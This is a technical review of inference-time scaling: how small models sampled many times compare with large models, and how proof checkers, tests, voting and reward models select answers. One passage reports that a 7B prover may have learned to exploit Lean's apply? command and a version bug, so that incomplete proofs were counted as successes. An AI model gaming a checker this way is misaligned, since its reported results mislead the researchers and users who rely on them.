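An even smaller prover has since overtaken the 671B model. Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Pythagoras-Prover* that their 4B model proved 86.1% of the test problems with 32 samples. Part of the improvement may come from familiarity with the benchmark. When the team rewrote its statements into similar new ones, every model they tested scored lower, and the 4B model matched the 32B model from Lin and colleagues.

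The benchmark is also small, with 244 problems, so the 2.2-point gap between the 8B and 671B models at 32 samples is about five problems.

#### Using the checker's error messages

All these comparisons assume independent samples, but Lean also reports where a proof fails, and a model can use that message to repair the proof. Lin and colleagues let their 8B model revise each failed proof up to twice. With 32 attempts, it proved 86.7% of the problems, slightly more than with 128 independent samples (86.5%). The repairs raised the limit on tokens per attempt from 30,000 to 40,000, so they added far fewer tokens than quadrupling the number of samples would. When Lin and colleagues removed the error messages, the scores dropped significantly.

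Large commercial models also benefit from feedback. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) gave each model 32 tries at 50 problems from each of two benchmarks. Every model did better when each try built on feedback from the last than when the tries were independent. The two best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, cost up to $0.075 per attempt on average.

In real mathematical work, the comparison often depends on the cost of each finished proof. *Numina Fuse* (2026), which describes a system for translating mathematics into Lean, reports a test in which each model had one attempt at 52 lemmas, small theorems that a larger proof relies on. The cost per solved lemma, including failed attempts, differed more than tenfold between models of similar accuracy. The developers therefore use inexpensive models to search for proofs and a frontier model to direct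 the work.

#### How a wrong proof can pass

Proof checkers have also accepted some wrong answers. Ren and colleagues were surprised that their 7B model, when writing proofs without reasoning first, solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the 671B model had missed. They attributed this to the smaller model's use of a technique for handling the sizes of finite sets, which the larger model did not use.

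*LeanTree* (2025) offers a less flattering explanation. At least two of the published PutnamBench proofs used `apply?`, a Lean command that searches for useful theorems and leaves a proof incomplete if it stays in the final text. The 7B model may have learned to exploit the command during training, while the 671B model may not have. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, trace the problem to a bug that let Lean versions before 4.20.0 report success for such proofs without the usual kernel check. They found at least three affected proofs, one on MiniF2F and two from the 7B model on PutnamBench. Lin and colleagues also tested with an affected version of Lean, but their proofs did not necessarily use the bug.

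The kernel also checks only the formal statement, which may not match the original problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, including MiniF2F and ProofNet. The software proved 398 of the faults it found, for example by finding a counterexample to the theorem or showing that its assumptions contradict each other. A false theorem limits every model's coverage. Contradictory assumptions make a theorem trivial to prove, which can help a weak model if it draws enough samples to find the contradiction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that such defects can raise or lower scores.

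### When tests pass wrong programs

When tests pass some wrong programs, extra samples can raise accuracy only up to a limit, which a short formula gives. Suppose that each sample is right with probability p, that the tests pass every right program, and that they pass a wrong one with probability f. A sample is right and passes with probability p, and it is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p) × f. If the system returns the first program that passes, that program is right with probability

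p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose each sample from a small model is correct with probability p = 0.1, and the tests pass every correct answer and a fraction f = 0.2 of wrong ones. A sample that passes is then correct with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.18), or 0.36. More samples can't raise the small model's accuracy above this, so a large model with p = 0.5 does better with a single untested answer. With the same tests and enough samples, the large model reaches 0.83.

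Solving the formula for p gives the minimum one-shot accuracy that the small model needs on a problem to match one large-model answer, even with an unlimited budget:

| Wrong programs that pass | Large model right 50% of the time | Right 70% | Right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.0% | 2.3% | 8.3% |
| 1 in 20 | 4.8% | 10.4% | 31.0% |
| 1 in 5 | 16.7% | 31.8% | 64.3% |

With a perfect checker, a small model with any success rate above zero could match a large one given enough samples. When the tests are imperfect, they have to be much more accurate as the gap between the models grows. If the small model is right 10% of the time and the large one 90%, the tests have to catch about 99% of wrong programs before extra samples can close the gap.

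Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024; an earlier version was titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*). They used the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP to select programs, then graded them with the much larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. They drew at least 200 samples per problem on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+ from a range of models. One program that passed the original tests was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded decimals down to whole numbers. The original tests missed the error because they contained only whole numbers.

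Among programs that passed the tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often, and the relationship was nearly linear across several model families. For many of the weaker models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's one-shot accuracy, so no number of samples from them could match one GPT-4o answer. For 70 of 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of 321 MBPP problems, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the original tests were correct.

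#### Why the best number of samples can be small

Extra samples go mostly to hard problems, because the easy ones pass within a few tries. Stroebl and colleagues model this with figures based on Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In their model, each sample has a 0.87 probability of solving a problem if it is among the easier 58% and 0.13 if it is among the other 42%, and a quarter of wrong programs pass the tests.

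By the formula above, a passing program is right 96% of the time on an easy problem and 37% of the time on a hard one. With unlimited samples, accuracy therefore rises from 56% to about 72%, while a perfect checker would bring it to 100%.

If a wrong program does harm, sampling should stop much earlier. Suppose a right program scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and returning nothing scores 0. With these figures, a second attempt raises the average score per problem by 0.023, but a third lowers it by 0.011, so two attempts are best. If a wrong program scores −2, the model should try only once.

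In the actual samples, when a wrong program was penalized four times as much as a right one was rewarded, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models that Stroebl and colleagues plotted. This limit varies between models. The share of wrong programs rose quickly with the number of attempts for Llama-3.1 70B but much more slowly for Code Llama, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

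#### What this means for the Code Llama results

Hassid and colleagues used the same tests to select programs and to grade them, so wrong programs that pass the tests are counted as correct. On HumanEval, using as many arithmetic operations as one 70B answer, the 7B model leads 62% to 46.7%. Even if all of the 70B model's passing programs were right, about a quarter of the 7B model's would have to be wrong to erase that lead. The small model's advantage is least certain at large budgets. At 16 times the budget, the 7B model solves about 90% and the 70B model 87.3%, and the lead would disappear if the share of passing programs that are wrong were about 3 percentage points higher for the 7B model.

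Developers often have few tests or ask a model to write them, so their tests may be weaker than those in the benchmarks. Using a larger model to write the tests may not help much. When Galanti and colleagues drew 500 programs per problem from a 7B model, replacing the 7B test writer with a 32B one changed the accuracy of the selected programs by only 0.5 percentage points on MBPP+ and 1.2 on HumanEval+. They conclude that the generated tests miss some of the behaviour that distinguishes right programs from wrong ones.

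### When tests reject right programs

Tests can also reject correct programs, which favours the model with more attempts. Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the dataset labels correct. Of the 122 problems with Python 3 solutions, 35 had at least one such solution that failed. Some problems allow several valid outputs, but the tests accept only one. In others, some of the test inputs that the dataset's creators generated automatically broke the problem's rules.

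When a problem has several valid outputs but the tests accept only one, a correct program can fail by printing a different one. Suppose the small model is right 15% of the time and the large one 90%, ten small-model samples take as much compute as one large-model answer, and the tests accept a random 30% of correct programs. With sound tests, the large model's answer would pass 90% of the time, and at least one of the small model's ten samples would pass 80% of the time. With the faulty tests, those rates fall to 27% and 37%, so the benchmark ranks the small model first because it had ten chances to print the expected output. The 70B Llama model led on CodeContests despite this bias against it.

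In SWE-bench Lite, Brown and colleagues found 34 problems, 11.3% of the total, whose tests gave different results when rerun on the same solution. For 30 of the 34, the tests sometimes failed even the reference solution. Two of the problems involve Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a program that does not sort its output passes on some runs and fails on others. A model that makes 250 attempts at a problem with such tests has 250 chances for a flawed program to pass. For the 34 problems, Brown and colleagues ran the tests 11 times on each solution and used the majority result. They also recalculated the scores without these problems and found a similar pattern.

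## When no checker exists: voting and reward models

For a competition problem without an answer key, or a question about chemistry, no automatic test can tell a system which of its samples is right. The system has to choose on weaker evidence, and it often chooses wrongly even when the right answer is among the samples. This hurts small models most, because their advantage depends on drawing many samples and keeping a good one. On MATH and GSM8K, Llama-3-8B has higher coverage than Llama-3-70B at every compute budget, but without a checker, thousands of samples from the 8B model score below a single sample from the 70B model.

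### Three ways to choose an answer

Majority voting, or self-consistency, returns the most common final answer, even if it has fewer than half the votes.

Best-of-n draws n samples and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Weighted voting combines best-of-n with majority voting by adding up the scores of all samples that share an answer and returning the answer with the largest total.

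The three rules can disagree about the same samples. Suppose a model answers a question six times:

| Final answer | Reward scores of the samples | Votes | Highest score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9, 0.7 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 15 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Majority voting returns 15, best-of-n returns 20 and weighted voting returns 12.

Both kinds of voting need answers that the system can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two correct programs rarely match word for word, so voting on their text does not work. A reward model can score any kind of text, but it has to process every sample.

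### What voting converges to

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved in *Inference Scaling Laws* that, as the number of samples grows without limit, the vote settles on the answer the model is most likely to give, counting every line of reasoning that leads to it. The chance that the vote returns any other answer shrinks exponentially with the number of samples. In the limit, voting is therefore right only on problems where the model's most likely answer is correct.

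Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 35% of the time, and spreads the other 35% over answers that hardly ever repeat. With ties broken at random, the results are:

| Samples | Chance that at least one is right | Chance that the vote is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 42% |
| 100 | 100% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 2.5% |

Ten votes do better than one because scattered wrong answers each get too few votes to win. After that, on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong, more votes only make that answer more certain to win.

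If the two percentages were swapped, the vote would be right 58% of the time with 10 samples, 73% with 100 and 97.5% with 1,000. So convergence can be slow when two answers are nearly tied, even though it is exponential. The proof bounds the chance of error with n samples by a multiple of exp(−nδ²/2), where δ is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers. If the correct answer had a probability of 50% and its closest rival 20%, about 26 samples would be enough to reach 97.5%.

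With enough samples, weighted voting similarly settles on the answer with the largest product of probability and average reward score. In the example, the correct answer wins if its average score is more than 35/30, or about 1.17, times that of the wrong answer. Average scores of 0.8 for the correct answer and 0.6 for the wrong one would be enough, but 0.66 and 0.6 would not.

*Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that weighted voting can stay below the best achievable result no matter how many samples it gets, even when the reward scores are exact. For example, a correct answer that appears in 5% of samples and always scores 1.0 has a weight of 0.05, so it loses to a wrong answer that appears in 60% of samples and scores 0.1, which has a weight of 0.06.

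Best-of-n would return the correct answer in that case, because it ignores popularity. With an imperfect reward model, though, it can also return a rare wrong answer that scores too highly, and drawing more samples produces more of these answers. Cobbe and colleagues gave this explanation for why their system got worse beyond 400 samples. As a remedy, *Majority of the Bests* (2025) proposes drawing many random subsets of the existing samples, finding the top-scoring answer in each, and returning the one that wins most often. This method beat best-of-n and both kinds of voting in most of 30 test setups, with negligible extra computation.

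### Coverage keeps rising after accuracy stops

Brown and colleagues tried all three rules on the 10,000 samples per problem that they had drawn for MATH and GSM8K, with an 8B reward model. For Llama-3-8B on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the rule that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4%. All three rules levelled off at around 100 samples.

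The theorem predicts this for majority voting, since a correct answer that turns up once in 1,000 samples cannot become the most common one. The reward model could also use the reasoning in each sample. Most of the correct GSM8K samples that Brown and colleagues checked by hand were soundly reasoned, even on problems the generating model rarely solved, so a better selector could in principle have found them.

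The size comparison then gives a different result. Bay and Yearick computed average one-sample accuracy from the same data, and the limit of majority voting on GSM8K. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025), in *Best-of-∞*, estimated the voting limit for newer reasoning models from at least 80 samples per problem. The table compares the smaller model's result with many samples to a larger model's result with one sample, within the same family. The MATH figure is the 41.4% that Brown and colleagues reached with 10,000 samples, and the others are voting limits.

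| Benchmark | Smaller model | One sample | Many samples | Larger model | One sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Llama-3 8B | 27% | 41.4% | Llama-3 70B | 48% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3 8B | 77% | 87% | Llama-3 70B | 93% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B | 73.5% | 80.0% | Qwen3-14B | 83.0% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | 73.3% | Qwen3-14B | 74.4% |

Taking many samples added 7 to 14 points to the smaller model's score, but the larger model started 9 to 21 points ahead. No amount of compute closes the gap, because the smaller model has already reached its limit. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the difference on AIME 2025 is a third of a problem and the two are effectively tied. Voting also helps the larger model, raising Qwen3-14B to 80.0% on AIME 2025 and Llama-3-70B to 97% on GSM8K.

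A small model can therefore beat a large one without a checker only if it starts close behind, or if its most common answer is right much more often than its average sample. The second condition holds for some weak models. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 samples per problem from Llama-3.2-1B on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. One sample was right 27% of the time, and voting reached 45% by about 64 samples, while coverage climbed to 88%. The model gave the correct answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. On another 25%, the correct answer won with a minority of the votes because the errors were spread over many wrong answers.

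### When more votes mean fewer right answers

Wrong answers are more likely to coincide on multiple-choice questions, because there are few options. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from two small models for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. Voting raised average accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B, but it lowered the expected score on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

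The theorem explains this pattern. When the correct answer is not the most likely one, voting removes the chance a single sample had of being right. That chance is always below 50%, and the largest losses were 47 and 46 points. When the correct answer is narrowly the most likely of four, voting can add far more, and a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points. These large gains outweighed many small losses.

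By the simple rule, 64 samples from an 8B model take about seven times the arithmetic of one 70B answer, which is a lot of computation for four points. Wunderlich and colleagues similarly found that a single 70B answer can be more efficient on multiple-choice questions.

Bahuguna found that agreement among the samples was a poor guide to whether the vote could be trusted. Among the questions with the most agreement, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%. A rule that drew eight samples and stopped if three-quarters of them agreed used 63% (Qwen) and 71% (Llama) as many samples as always voting with 64. This saved compute but left accuracy almost unchanged.

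Very small models with few votes have a similar problem. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared one greedy answer with a vote over five samples for Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, each at full and reduced precision, on GSM8K and MATH-500. Voting gained 1.5 to 7 points in seven of the eight comparisons and lost 3 points in the eighth. Each comparison used 200 problems and one set of samples, so the 3-point loss is a difference of only six problems.

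Voting replaced a correct greedy answer with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of the problems, a larger effect than is visible in the averages. In 80% to 90% of these cases, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. Yang and colleagues also tested a rule that votes only when the model's probabilities suggest that the greedy answer is doubtful. This rule used 36% to 79% less compute than always voting and kept about 98% of the accuracy, although the 98% figure has wide uncertainty.

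### Choosing a program without running it

Programmers often want a suggestion before any tests exist. For this case, Hassid and colleagues ranked 2,000 programs per problem from Code Llama 7B, on HumanEval and MBPP, by the average log-probability of their tokens. They used each of the four Code Llama sizes as the ranker. Ranking a program is much faster than writing one, because a model can process all the tokens of a finished program at once.

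To estimate how well a system with k samples would do, they considered every possible group of k programs and counted the groups whose highest-ranked program passes the tests. Suppose there are four programs and only the ones ranked second and third are correct. Three of the six possible pairs contain the first-ranked program, so the system picks it and fails. In the other three pairs, the higher-ranked program is correct, so the system's estimated accuracy is 50%. Coverage at k = 2 would be 83%, since five of the six pairs contain at least one correct program.

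The 7B model did better by ranking its own programs than by giving one greedy answer, and using a larger model to rank them helped more. At equal running time, the ranked 7B programs were sometimes as good as one random sample from the 13B or 34B model, but one greedy answer from a larger model consistently beat them. Hassid and colleagues also tried LEVER, a separately trained verifier that normally uses the results of running each program. Without those results, it did not improve on the simple ranking.

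The same 7B model beats the 70B model on these two benchmarks only when tests choose the program.

### Model size against number of samples

To measure the trade-off between model size and number of samples, Wu and colleagues trained five Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on solutions to GSM8K problems. They then compared the models' error rates at different amounts of compute per question, using weighted voting to choose answers. Small models did best at low budgets, but their accuracy levelled off and larger models overtook them. The best model at 2⁴⁷ FLOPs per question was larger than the best at 2⁴¹ or 2⁴⁴.

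They summarised the results in a formula that links the budget C, in FLOPs per question, to the best number of parameters N:

log₁₀(C) = 1.19 × log₁₀(N) + 2.03

The best model size for a budget of C FLOPs is 10^((log₁₀ C − 2.03)/1.19) parameters. For 2⁴⁴ FLOPs, log₁₀ C is 13.25, the exponent is 9.42 and the best size is about 2.7 billion parameters. The last column below assumes two FLOPs per parameter per token and about 164 tokens per answer, the length implied by Wu and colleagues' GSM8K figures for another model.

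| Budget per question | Best size by the formula | Samples it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁴¹ (2.2 trillion FLOPs) | 0.46B | about 14 |
| 2⁴⁴ (17.6 trillion) | 2.7B | about 20 |
| 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 15B | about 28 |

When the compute budget grows eightfold, the best model size grows 5.7 times and the best number of samples only 1.4 times. By the formula, the best use of the budget without a checker is to draw a few dozen samples from the largest model that can be sampled that many times, rather than thousands from a tiny one.

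The evidence for the formula is limited to one old family of models and one set of grade-school problems, and the formula's model size for the largest budget is larger than any tested. A 34B reward model selected the answers. It was larger than any of the models that generated them, and the FLOP totals don't include the compute used to run it.

Wu and colleagues' other experiments also suggest that the formula does not transfer. They compared the 7B and 34B versions of Llemma, a family of language models for mathematics, on MATH-500. The 7B model stayed ahead until it drew about 128 samples, which take about 500 trillion FLOPs. The formula gives 44B as the best size for that budget, so following it would have meant switching to the 34B model at a much smaller budget.

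The table shows when the smaller Llemma model wins. It compares 32 samples from the 7B model with eight from the 34B model, and the eight samples took about 21% more arithmetic.

| Selector | MATH-500, 7B | MATH-500, 34B | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | 30.0% | 33.0% | 68.5% | 78.4% |
| Majority voting | 41.0% | 39.9% | 80.0% | 84.3% |
| Best-of-n | 41.7% | 40.4% | 85.6% | 86.7% |
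| Weighted voting | 43.5% | 41.0% | 85.4% | 86.0% |

The small model overtook the large one on MATH-500, where they started 3 points apart, but not on GSM8K, where they started 10 points apart. The reward model, which is five times the small model's size, cut the GSM8K gap from about 4 points to about 1, so much of the small model's performance came from the reward model's selection.

*Reproduce the inference time scaling exp*, a blog post that ran a similar experiment with Llama and Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500, did count the reward model's compute. Small models gained more from extra samples than large ones, but a suitably chosen larger model could still be more accurate for similar or less compute. Majority voting was sometimes slightly more compute-efficient than weighting by reward, because scoring every sample took so much compute.

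### Steering the samples instead of choosing among them

The limit on voting applies to samples that the model draws independently. Wu and colleagues tried to get past it with REBASE (reward balanced search), which uses a reward model that scores each step of a solution, and spends more of the budget on promising partial solutions. To produce N solutions, it works as follows:

1. The model writes N versions of the first step.
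2. The reward model scores each version.
3. The system divides the N continuations among the versions in proportion to exp(score / 0.1), rounded to whole numbers.
4. The model writes the continuations, and the process repeats until N solutions are complete. Each finished solution reduces the number of continuations left to hand out.

Suppose N is 4 and the first steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Their shares of the four continuations are 2.79, 1.02, 0.14 and 0.05. The system therefore continues the first version three times and the second once, and drops the other two.

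On MATH-500 with weighted voting, Llemma 7B scored 46.8% with 32 REBASE solutions and 45.5% with 256 independent samples, which used nearly seven times as much arithmetic. The 34B model also improved, from 46.7% with 64 independent samples to 49.2% with 32 REBASE solutions, while using about 40% less arithmetic. Most of the gain came from the harder problems. Wu and colleagues suggest that dropping weak partial solutions makes the correct answer more common among the finished ones, which would raise the accuracy that voting approaches as samples are added.

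At similar budgets with REBASE, the 7B model scored 46.8% on MATH-500 using 32 solutions, while the 34B model scored 42.9% using eight. On GSM8K the two were almost level, at 87.3% and 86.9%. Monte Carlo tree search, another search method, explores many continuations to estimate the value of each step. It did worse than independent sampling at every budget and left many solutions unfinished.

### Newer models and stronger selectors

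For recent reasoning models, which write long chains of working before they answer, majority voting can be the best of the simple selectors. Komiyama and colleagues drew groups of five answers to AIME 2025 problems from GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. Majority voting was right 85.4% of the time, while the other methods, which included reward models and asking a language model to judge, scored between 75.8% and 82.9%. A perfect selector would have scored 91.0% with the same five answers, slightly more than the 90.0% that majority voting reaches with unlimited samples.

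Wu and colleagues found the opposite, with reward scores nearly always improving on a plain vote. One possible reason for the difference is that GPT-OSS-20B is right in about three out of four samples, which leaves little for a reward model to correct.

Combining votes from different models can also raise the accuracy limit. On AIME 2025, unlimited voting reaches 90.0% for GPT-OSS-20B and 73.3% for Nemotron-Nano-9B, but 93.3% for a weighted mixture of the two. The gain over GPT-OSS-20B is one problem out of 30, and Komiyama and colleagues chose the weights on the same problems.

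Other work reduces the compute needed to reach the limit. Komiyama and colleagues' system keeps sampling until the evidence that the leading answer is the model's most probable one passes a threshold. On MATH-500, an average of three samples per problem matched ten votes, and an average of about ten matched 100. The saving in tokens was smaller, because the system stops early mainly on easy problems, which have short answers. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) gives a rule that stops sampling once the remaining samples could not change the winner, so the result is always the same as that of the full vote. For example, if ten votes are planned and one answer leads its nearest rival five to one after seven samples, the three remaining samples can bring the rival only to four.

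Better selectors have made some progress on long tasks. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) used a general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to compare two attempts at a task and score each from 1 to 20. An ordinary judge outputs only the most probable score, so it often gives both attempts the same one, as happened in 27% of comparisons in their tests. Their verifier averages all 20 scores, weighted by the model's probability for each, which eliminated the ties. It also repeats each comparison and checks separately whether the attempt meets the requirements, produces the right output and avoids errors.

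Comparing every pair of attempts would take too long for large groups, so the system runs a short tournament:

1. It arranges the attempts in a random ring and compares each with its neighbours, so that every attempt appears once in the first position and once in the second. This cancels any preference the verifier has for one position.
2. It picks the few attempts with the best results as reference points.
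3. It compares all the other attempts with these, and the reference attempts with each other, then returns the attempt with the best average result.

With 20 attempts and three reference points, this takes 74 comparisons instead of 190.

Kwok and colleagues used the verifier to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each task in Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks. Accuracy averaged 83.1% for a single attempt and rose to 86.5% with the verifier, while a perfect selector would have reached 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, the verifier chose among one attempt each from three different models. It reached 78.2%, compared with 76.1% for an average attempt, 76.8% for the best of the three models and 84.4% for a perfect selector. The verifier achieved 38% of the possible improvement over an average attempt on Terminal-Bench V2 and 25% on SWE-bench Verified.

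Selecting the correct answer is harder when few attempts are correct, as with a small model on a difficult task. In a separate test, the verifier with all three questions picked the correct attempt in 78% of pairs with one correct and one wrong attempt. If the scores of correct and wrong attempts follow bell curves of equal width, this verifier would find the only correct attempt among ten about 37% of the time, compared with 10% for a random pick and 100% for a perfect checker.

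## Charging for the reward model and giving the large model a fair chance

A reward model has to read every sample, and reading a token takes as much arithmetic as writing one. A scored sample therefore costs as much as a sample from a model with the parameters of both. If the large model gives one unscored answer and all answers are equally long, equal arithmetic buys

small-model samples = large size / (small size + reward model size)

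For a 3B model against a 405B model, the reward model's size matters more than the small model's own:

| Reward model | 3B samples for one 405B answer |
|---|---|
| None | 135 |
| 1.5B | 90 |
| 7B | 40 |
| 72B | 5 |

These sizes come from *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which makes the best-known claim that search can substitute for model size.

### The claim that a 1B model can beat a 405B model

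Liu and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B on MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME. They paired the language models with seven open reward models, from 1.5B to 72B, that score each step of a solution. Most experiments used budgets of 4, 16, 64 or 256 candidates per problem, with either best-of-n or one of two forms of search.

In beam search, the reward model steers the writing. With 16 candidates and four continuations per surviving step, it works as follows:

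1. The model writes 16 versions of the first step.
2. The reward model scores them, and the system keeps the best four.
3. The model writes four continuations of each, which makes 16 again.
4. The system repeats the scoring and pruning until the solutions are complete, then chooses among their final answers by vote or by score.

All the surviving candidates can descend from a single early step, so one wrong score near the start can spoil the whole search. A variant called diverse verifier tree search splits the 16 candidates into four groups and searches each separately, which preserves four lines of reasoning. In both versions, the language model generates about as many tokens as it would for 16 independent solutions, and the reward model processes all of them.

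The main results against the 405B version of Llama 3.1, which gave one greedy answer per problem, were:

| System | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 405B, one greedy answer | 71.4% | 23.3% |
| 1B with search | 66.2% | 16.7% |
| 1B with search, 512 candidates | 72.2% | 10.0% |
| 3B with search | 75.6% | 30.0% |

The claim in the title depends on the third row. The 1B model's lead on MATH-500 is 0.8 points, or four problems out of 500. If the two systems' results have a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±4 points, so the data do not show which is better. On AIME the 1B model solved three problems and the 405B model solved seven. The larger budget did not help there, since the 1B model had solved five with fewer candidates. A 32B model also had to extract the 1B model's final answers, because some outputs did not mark them in the required format.

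The 3B result is stronger, with a lead of 4.2 points on MATH-500, although its lead on AIME is only two problems. Liu and colleagues describe it as beating a model 135 times larger, up from 23 times in earlier work. Hugging Face's 2024 blog post *Scaling test-time compute* had shown 1B and 3B Llama models overtaking the 8B and 70B versions on MATH-500. Like the factor of thirty in the 2021 OpenAI experiment, 135 is a ratio of model sizes, not a saving in compute.

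### What the published FLOP totals include

Liu and colleagues also claim that the small system is more efficient, listing 3.07 × 10¹⁷ inference FLOPs for the 3B system and 4.25 × 10¹⁷ for the 405B model. At 810 billion FLOPs per token, the 405B figure is enough for about 525,000 tokens, or 1,050 for each MATH-500 problem, so the totals evidently cover the whole benchmark.

The 3B model has about 3.2 billion parameters, so its compute total is enough to generate about 48 million tokens if none is spent on anything else. That is 96,000 tokens per problem, or 256 solutions of about 375 tokens. The total is consistent with counting generation alone, since 256 is the largest standard sample budget and 375 tokens is a normal solution length for these problems.

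The total could also include a 7B reward model that processes every token once. It would then cover 15 million tokens, or 64 solutions per problem at about 470 tokens each, which is just as plausible. Neither the paper nor its appendix states which reward model or budget produced the 3B row, or whether the total includes scoring. The 3B model scores 75.6% in the comparison with the 405B model and 78.2% in a summary of the best results, so the paper reports at least two setups for it.

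The training column offers a clue. It gives 1.62 × 10²³ FLOPs for the 3B system and 7.56 × 10²³ for a 7B model, so the 3B system's training total cannot include a 7B reward model. If the inference column also covers only the model that writes the answers, charging for the reward model gives:

| Reward model | FLOPs for scoring | System's total | Relative to the 405B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | – | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ | 0.7 |
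| 1.5B | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.1 |
| 7B | 6.7 × 10¹⁷ | 9.8 × 10¹⁷ | 2.3 |
| 72B | 6.9 × 10¹⁸ | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | 17 |

On this reading, running even the smallest of the seven reward models would cancel the saving. The efficiency claim holds only if the published figure includes scoring, and the paper does not establish that it does.

The table assumes that the reward model keeps its KV cache between steps and reads each token once. The solutions used to train one of the reward models averaged 333 tokens, with 58 tokens per step, or about six steps. A reward model that reread the whole partial solution at every step would process about 3.5 times as many tokens for a solution like that.

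#### A mixture of experts charged at full size

The same FLOP table lists 4.03 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs for one answer per problem from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and 8.15 × 10¹⁷ for a 7B model with search, which DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions.

R1 is a mixture of experts with 671B parameters, of which 37B are active for each token. The table almost certainly counts all 671B, because its figure for R1 then implies about 6,000 tokens per problem, a realistic length for a reasoning model. If the figure counted only active parameters, it would imply 109,000 tokens, far too many for one answer. Correcting the count to 37B reduces R1's total to 2.2 × 10¹⁷, about a quarter of the 7B system's total, which does not yet include the reward model.

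The abstract says that the 7B model beats R1 on both benchmarks, but the results show R1 ahead on MATH-500 by 97.3% to 95.2%. The 7B model leads on AIME by 83.3% to 79.8%, a difference of about one problem.

### The same check on the Llemma experiments

Wu and colleagues left their 34B reward model out of their FLOP totals. They list 10.0 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per MATH-500 problem for 256 samples from Llemma 7B, or 3.9 trillion per sample. One greedy answer, which needs no scoring, uses the same 3.9 trillion. Their appendix confirms the omission by listing the same FLOPs for majority voting, which uses no reward model, as for the two rules that use one.

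A 34B model takes about 4.9 times (34/7) as much arithmetic to read a token as the 7B model takes to write one. The last column below adds this arithmetic, in trillions of FLOPs per problem.

| System on MATH-500 | Accuracy | FLOPs as listed | FLOPs with scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 32 samples, majority vote | 41.0% | 125 | 125 |
| 34B, 8 samples, majority vote | 39.9% | 152 | 152 |
| 7B, 32 samples, weighted vote | 43.5% | 125 | 734 |
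| 34B, 8 samples, weighted vote | 41.0% | 152 | 305 |
| 7B, 256 samples, weighted vote | 45.5% | 1,000 | 5,860 |
| 34B, 64 samples, weighted vote | 46.7% | 1,210 | 2,420 |

The 7B model still leads by 1.1 points under majority voting, but its lead under weighted voting disappears. It reaches 43.5% using 734 trillion FLOPs, which is enough to generate and score 19 samples from the 34B model. Interpolating between eight and 64 samples suggests that the 34B model would reach about 43.4% with those 19. With 256 samples, the 7B model uses 2.4 times as many FLOPs as the 34B model with 64 and is less accurate.

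The omission matters even more for the formula that Wu and colleagues fitted to the small Pythia models. For a budget of 2.2 trillion FLOPs, the formula's recommended model size is 0.46B parameters. Scoring one of that model's roughly 14 answers with the 34B reward model takes 11 trillion FLOPs, five times the whole budget.

Counting the reward model's compute is less likely to overturn their finding that REBASE beats independent sampling. Both methods use the same generator and have the reward model score everything it writes, so the added compute raises both totals by about the same proportion.

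### Giving the large model the same search

The 405B model got one greedy answer, while the small models got search, a reward model and a choice of settings. Liu and colleagues did run the full treatment on Qwen2.5 models up to 72B, and those results on MATH-500 show how much the baseline matters:

| Model | One greedy answer | Majority vote | Best search result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.0% | 77.0% | 87.6% |
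| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.4% | 87.0% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% |

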